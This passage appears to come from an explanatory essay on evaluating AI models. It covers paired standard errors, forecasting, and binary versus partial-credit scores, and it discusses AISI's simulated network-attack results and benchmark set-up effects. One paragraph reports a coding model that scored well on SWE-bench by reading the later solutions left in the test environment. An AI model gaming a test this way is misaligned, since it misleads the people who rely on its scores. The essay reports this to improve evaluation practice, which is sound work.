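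For a ranking, then, evaluators should prefer a metric that separates the models clearly, and test all of them on the same items. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone is right on c questions, out of n, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c) / n

Suppose model A scores 75 percent and model B 70 percent on the same 200 questions, and they differ on only 20, with A right on 15 and B on 5. The standard error of the 5-point gap is about 2.2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give 4.5 points, and the gap would look like noise. Readers can't calculate the smaller standard error from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

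A ranking doesn't show how good the models are. The best of ten models may still be useless for the job, and the gap between the first and the second may be too small to matter.

### Planning a training run

A developer planning a large model should give more weight to predictive value. Within a fixed training recipe, the developer can use the loss on correct answers or the logarithm of the pass rate to forecast larger models' scores, as in the model ladder and OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. The developer also needs a tested relationship between the metric and a score that matters for the decision.

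The acceptable error in a forecast depends on how far the forecast is from the score that would change the decision. If a model has to reach 70 percent on some test to be worth training, and past forecasts were typically wrong by 4 points, a forecast of 82 percent is enough to justify the full run. With a forecast of 72 percent, the developer may want to train another medium-sized model before committing.

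The token budget can also distort such a forecast. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A curve based on a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations. The researchers recommend plotting each model's score against the computation it used and comparing generations over the same wide range.

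This is expensive, and evaluators often save money by testing fewer items. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, with five attempts at each for every model and type of feedback. Each problem is worth more than 8 percentage points, so a sample this small is enough to show a large effect of the budget but not a small difference between two models.

### Watching for a dangerous ability

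A government watching for a dangerous ability needs to know when a model has acquired it and, if possible, to have some warning beforehand. Detecting the ability requires a metric with descriptive usefulness, while advance warning requires one with predictive value, and a single metric rarely has both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether AI models could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model had completed it until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

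| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |

A policymaker who followed only full completions would have seen zero for every model until April, and then a sudden change. The zeros accurately showed that no model could yet take over this network alone. But Opus 4.6, which got halfway on average, received the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

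The average number of steps completed would have shown that the best model was already halfway through, but not whether the second half was harder or how soon another model might finish.

Ten runs per model are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, a model with no successes in ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about 21 percent of the time. The completions show that Mythos Preview could finish, but by themselves are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't.

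### Would the average have forecast the first completion?

A completed run counts as 32 steps, so an average of 16 could mean that every run stops halfway, or that half the runs finish and the rest fail immediately. The completion rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. To forecast from the average, someone has to assume how difficult the steps are.

The simplest assumption is that a model passes every step with the same probability s, and that a run ends at the first failure. Then

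average steps = s + s² + … + s³²

completion rate = s³²

For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 gives s ≈ 0.953 and a completion rate of about 22 percent. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 gives s ≈ 0.976 and a completion rate of about 46 percent.

A forecaster using this formula on Opus 4.6 would have concluded that completions were due already. That would have been a useful alarm a few weeks before the first one, though the formula was too optimistic for both models. (Both results are still compatible with it. At a rate of 22 percent, ten runs would all fail about 9 percent of the time.)

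The formula may underestimate how far unfinished runs get. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96, so the other seven averaged about 18. The formula predicts only about 13 or 14. Perhaps the earlier steps were easier and most runs got stuck in a harder part later on, but seven runs are too few to be sure.

Waiting for the average to approach 32 would have been a worse rule, since the first completion came when the average was 22. A reader could therefore have used the average to justify preparing for a completion, but not to predict its date or reliably estimate its probability.

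A better metric for forecasting would be the share of runs that pass each part of the attack. Evaluators could start some runs in the middle to collect results on parts that few models reach. Suppose a model completes the first half in 50 percent of its runs, and completes the second half in 10 percent of the runs that start there. Multiplying these gives an estimated success rate of 5 percent for the full attack. At that rate, ten full runs would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

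This estimate could easily be too high. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. A model that starts in the middle also avoids any problems its own earlier mistakes would have caused. Evaluators could check the method by comparing the estimate with the actual completion rate for models that sometimes finish.

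### How quickly the answer changed

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the first version had never completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. An earlier report, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, put GPT-5.5's average at around 22 steps, the same as the first Mythos Preview's.

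The two versions caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from the early version. Anyone reporting a score should therefore name the exact version, particularly if the score will be used in a trend.

AISI also tracks the length of shorter cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, a version of the time horizon. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A model finished the 20-hour network attack about seven months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes. At the estimated pace, going from 16 minutes to 20 hours would have taken about 29 months.

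The trend and the completions measured different things, so one doesn't refute the other. The time horizon required 80 percent success within 2.5 million tokens, while the attack counted as possible if a model succeeded even once within 100 million. A policymaker who read "80 percent horizon of 16 minutes" as the limit of what models could do would still have been badly surprised. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also far exceeded AISI's trend on the shorter tasks.

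The two standards can conflict in one test, as they do with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because it makes models comparable over time, and because without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped score is better for following a trend, while a score with a large budget better describes what a well-funded attacker could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues add that low budgets also matter because they show what people with few resources could do.

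Neither metric shows how a model would do against a defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and setting off alerts had no consequences for the model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says relevant tests now probably need active defenders, although such tests are much more expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

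A government that wants warning of an approaching ability should follow a graded metric and accept some false alarms. To decide whether the ability has arrived, it should measure full completions, with a generous budget and enough runs. Koyejo points out that a regulator usually can't try out a system and change its mind the way a firm can, which makes a missed warning worse than unnecessary preparation.

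### Comparing binary and partial scores

The results from The Last Ones also show that comparing percentages from different metrics can mislead. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on both metrics, completing 69 percent of the steps on average to Opus 4.6's 50 percent, and 30 percent of the runs to Opus 4.6's 0 percent. But someone who saw only Opus 4.6's 50 percent for steps and Mythos Preview's 30 percent for runs, both under the heading "score on The Last Ones", would think Opus 4.6 was the better attacker.

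Checking for statistical significance doesn't prevent the mistake of comparing numbers that measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which researchers compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new treatment with the share who survive three years on the old one. However many patients take part, the researchers can't tell which treatment is better unless they measure survival over the same period for both.

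Binary and partial-credit scores are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, five of the seven benchmarks score each attempt as 0 or 1. The other two, The Last Ones and HealthBench (a test of medical conversations), give partial credit. A mean of 0.5 on a binary benchmark implies that half the attempts succeeded completely, while on HealthBench it might mean that no answer was complete. The researchers plot the benchmarks separately, but averaging all seven would combine different kinds of quantities.

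No general formula converts one kind of score into the other, so evaluators can convert them only if they have kept the results for each item. In that case, it is simpler to publish both scores.

### Obstacles to graded metrics

Many graded metrics require the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, or the probabilities of only a few of the most likely tokens. An outside evaluator then can't calculate the log-probability of a correct answer to which the model assigns a low probability, or score the model on an expert's solution as Patel and colleagues did. Some of the most promising forecasting metrics are therefore available only to the developer, and outsiders can't check forecasts based on them.

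Models that reason before they answer create a further problem. The probability of an answer now depends on all the reasoning that the model might write first:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

The sum covers far too many possible texts to calculate. Reading off the probability after a single piece of reasoning doesn't help much, because by then the model usually gives one answer a probability close to 1.

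Evaluators have to sample instead. In the example of 17 × 24, model A gave the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and model B gave it 0.38. If both models reasoned first, an evaluator would need about 280 attempts from each to make the gap twice its standard error. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 2.8 million tokens per model for one arithmetic question. A benchmark with hundreds of questions needs far fewer attempts at each one to estimate the average, but progress on any single hard question is still difficult to see.

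Partial credit based on a rubric doesn't require probabilities, but it can reward useless work. Suppose an agent has to cancel a duplicate order, and the rubric has four equally weighted items: finding the duplicate, cancelling it, leaving the other orders alone, and sending the customer no unnecessary emails. An agent that does nothing scores 50 percent. An agent that finds the duplicate but doesn't cancel it scores 75 percent, even though the customer still gets two parcels.

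An evaluator can correct for the free points by testing an agent that does nothing and counting its score as zero, much as Krajewski and colleagues did with random guessing. The second agent's score then falls from 75 to 50 percent. The corrected score is better, but it can't replace the completion rate because the agent still gets credit for work that didn't help the customer.

All-or-nothing scoring can also reward a model for looking up the solution. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a coding model called IQuest-Coder, which beat much larger models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The test environment contained each program's full history, including later changes, and the model read the solutions there.

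The same article reports Epoch AI's findings on how much scores depend on the test set-up. The scaffold, which is the software that controls an agent and gives it tools, has the largest effect on agent tests.

| What changed | Test | Scores of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing library, with its own prompts and settings | GPQA Diamond | 74 to 80% |
| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points apart |
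| Scaffold, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points apart |
| Company running the model, with GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | from about 80% to below 40% |

Some of the 6-point range in the first row may be chance, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and the libraries sample answers with different amounts of randomness. Chance can't explain the last row. The Decoder lists causes such as cut-off answers, lower token limits than advertised, and settings that never reached the model. These faults tend to be worse when a model is new, which is also when people are most interested in its scores.

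Set-up effects are a problem for every metric, but they distort forecasts the most. A developer who fits a trend to small models and then changes the scaffold for the large one may mistake the effect of the new scaffold for a sudden gain in ability. Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make a ranking fully fair, since one scaffold can suit some models better than others. A buyer should test models in the set-up it will use. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability should use the strongest set-up available, because attackers can choose their own.

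### A procedure

The following steps apply to all four decisions, although a firm choosing a model can usually stop after the third.

1. State the decision and the result that would change it. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on a machine learning blog, defines evaluation as measuring the difference between what people said they expected of a system and how it performs. An evaluator who has stated no expectations can't say whether a score is good enough. For a government, the expectation might be that no model completes a simulated attack, with a single verified completion being enough to start a review.

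2. Report an all-or-nothing score beside a graded one, from the same outputs. The report should also name the model version, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.

3. Give the resolution and, for a score of zero, the highest success rate that the data allow. "0 of 10, so at most about 26 percent" is much harder to misread than "0 percent".

4. Choose the forecasting metric, the formula and the set-up before seeing the new results, and publish the choice with a date. MLOps Community's *Where's Your Pre-registration* (2025), written by a former physicist, asks for this habit in AI benchmarking. The forecast should give a probability or a range.

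5. Score the forecast and compare it with a simple rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that the next model will finish a test at least once in ten runs, while a rule based on past models gives 10 percent. If the model does finish, the squared errors are 0.36 (0.6²) and 0.81 (0.9²). If it doesn't, they are 0.16 and 0.01, and the simple rule wins. One result proves very little, so the evaluator should keep the score over many forecasts, including the failures.

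A drawback of using more metrics is that a developer could publish only the one that favours its model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that the pursuit of top scores has made benchmarks vulnerable to overfitting and gaming.

But limiting everyone to one metric removes only a small part of a developer's freedom to choose which score to report. A developer who can choose among three scaffolds, four token budgets and two metrics has 24 possible scores, or 12 if an authority bans one of the metrics. If each score had an independent 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance of at least one impressive score would be about 71 percent with 24 scores and 46 percent with 12. The real chances would be lower because the scores are related, but the set-up offers more choices than the metric does. If both metrics and the set-up are fixed beforehand and the developer must publish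 both scores, it can't choose which score to report.

Relying on a single metric also has a drawback. Iranmanesh (2026) argues that any dominant criterion favours what it can measure over everything else, and that the omissions are easy to overlook because the system seems to be working. For example, before April 2026 every model had the same score for full completions on The Last Ones, so that metric did not show any differences between them.

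If two metrics disagree, a developer may argue that the more favourable one was always the more important. The evaluator can prevent this by naming the deciding metric in the first step. If that metric is the completion rate, a rise in average steps can justify more testing but can't count as a pass.
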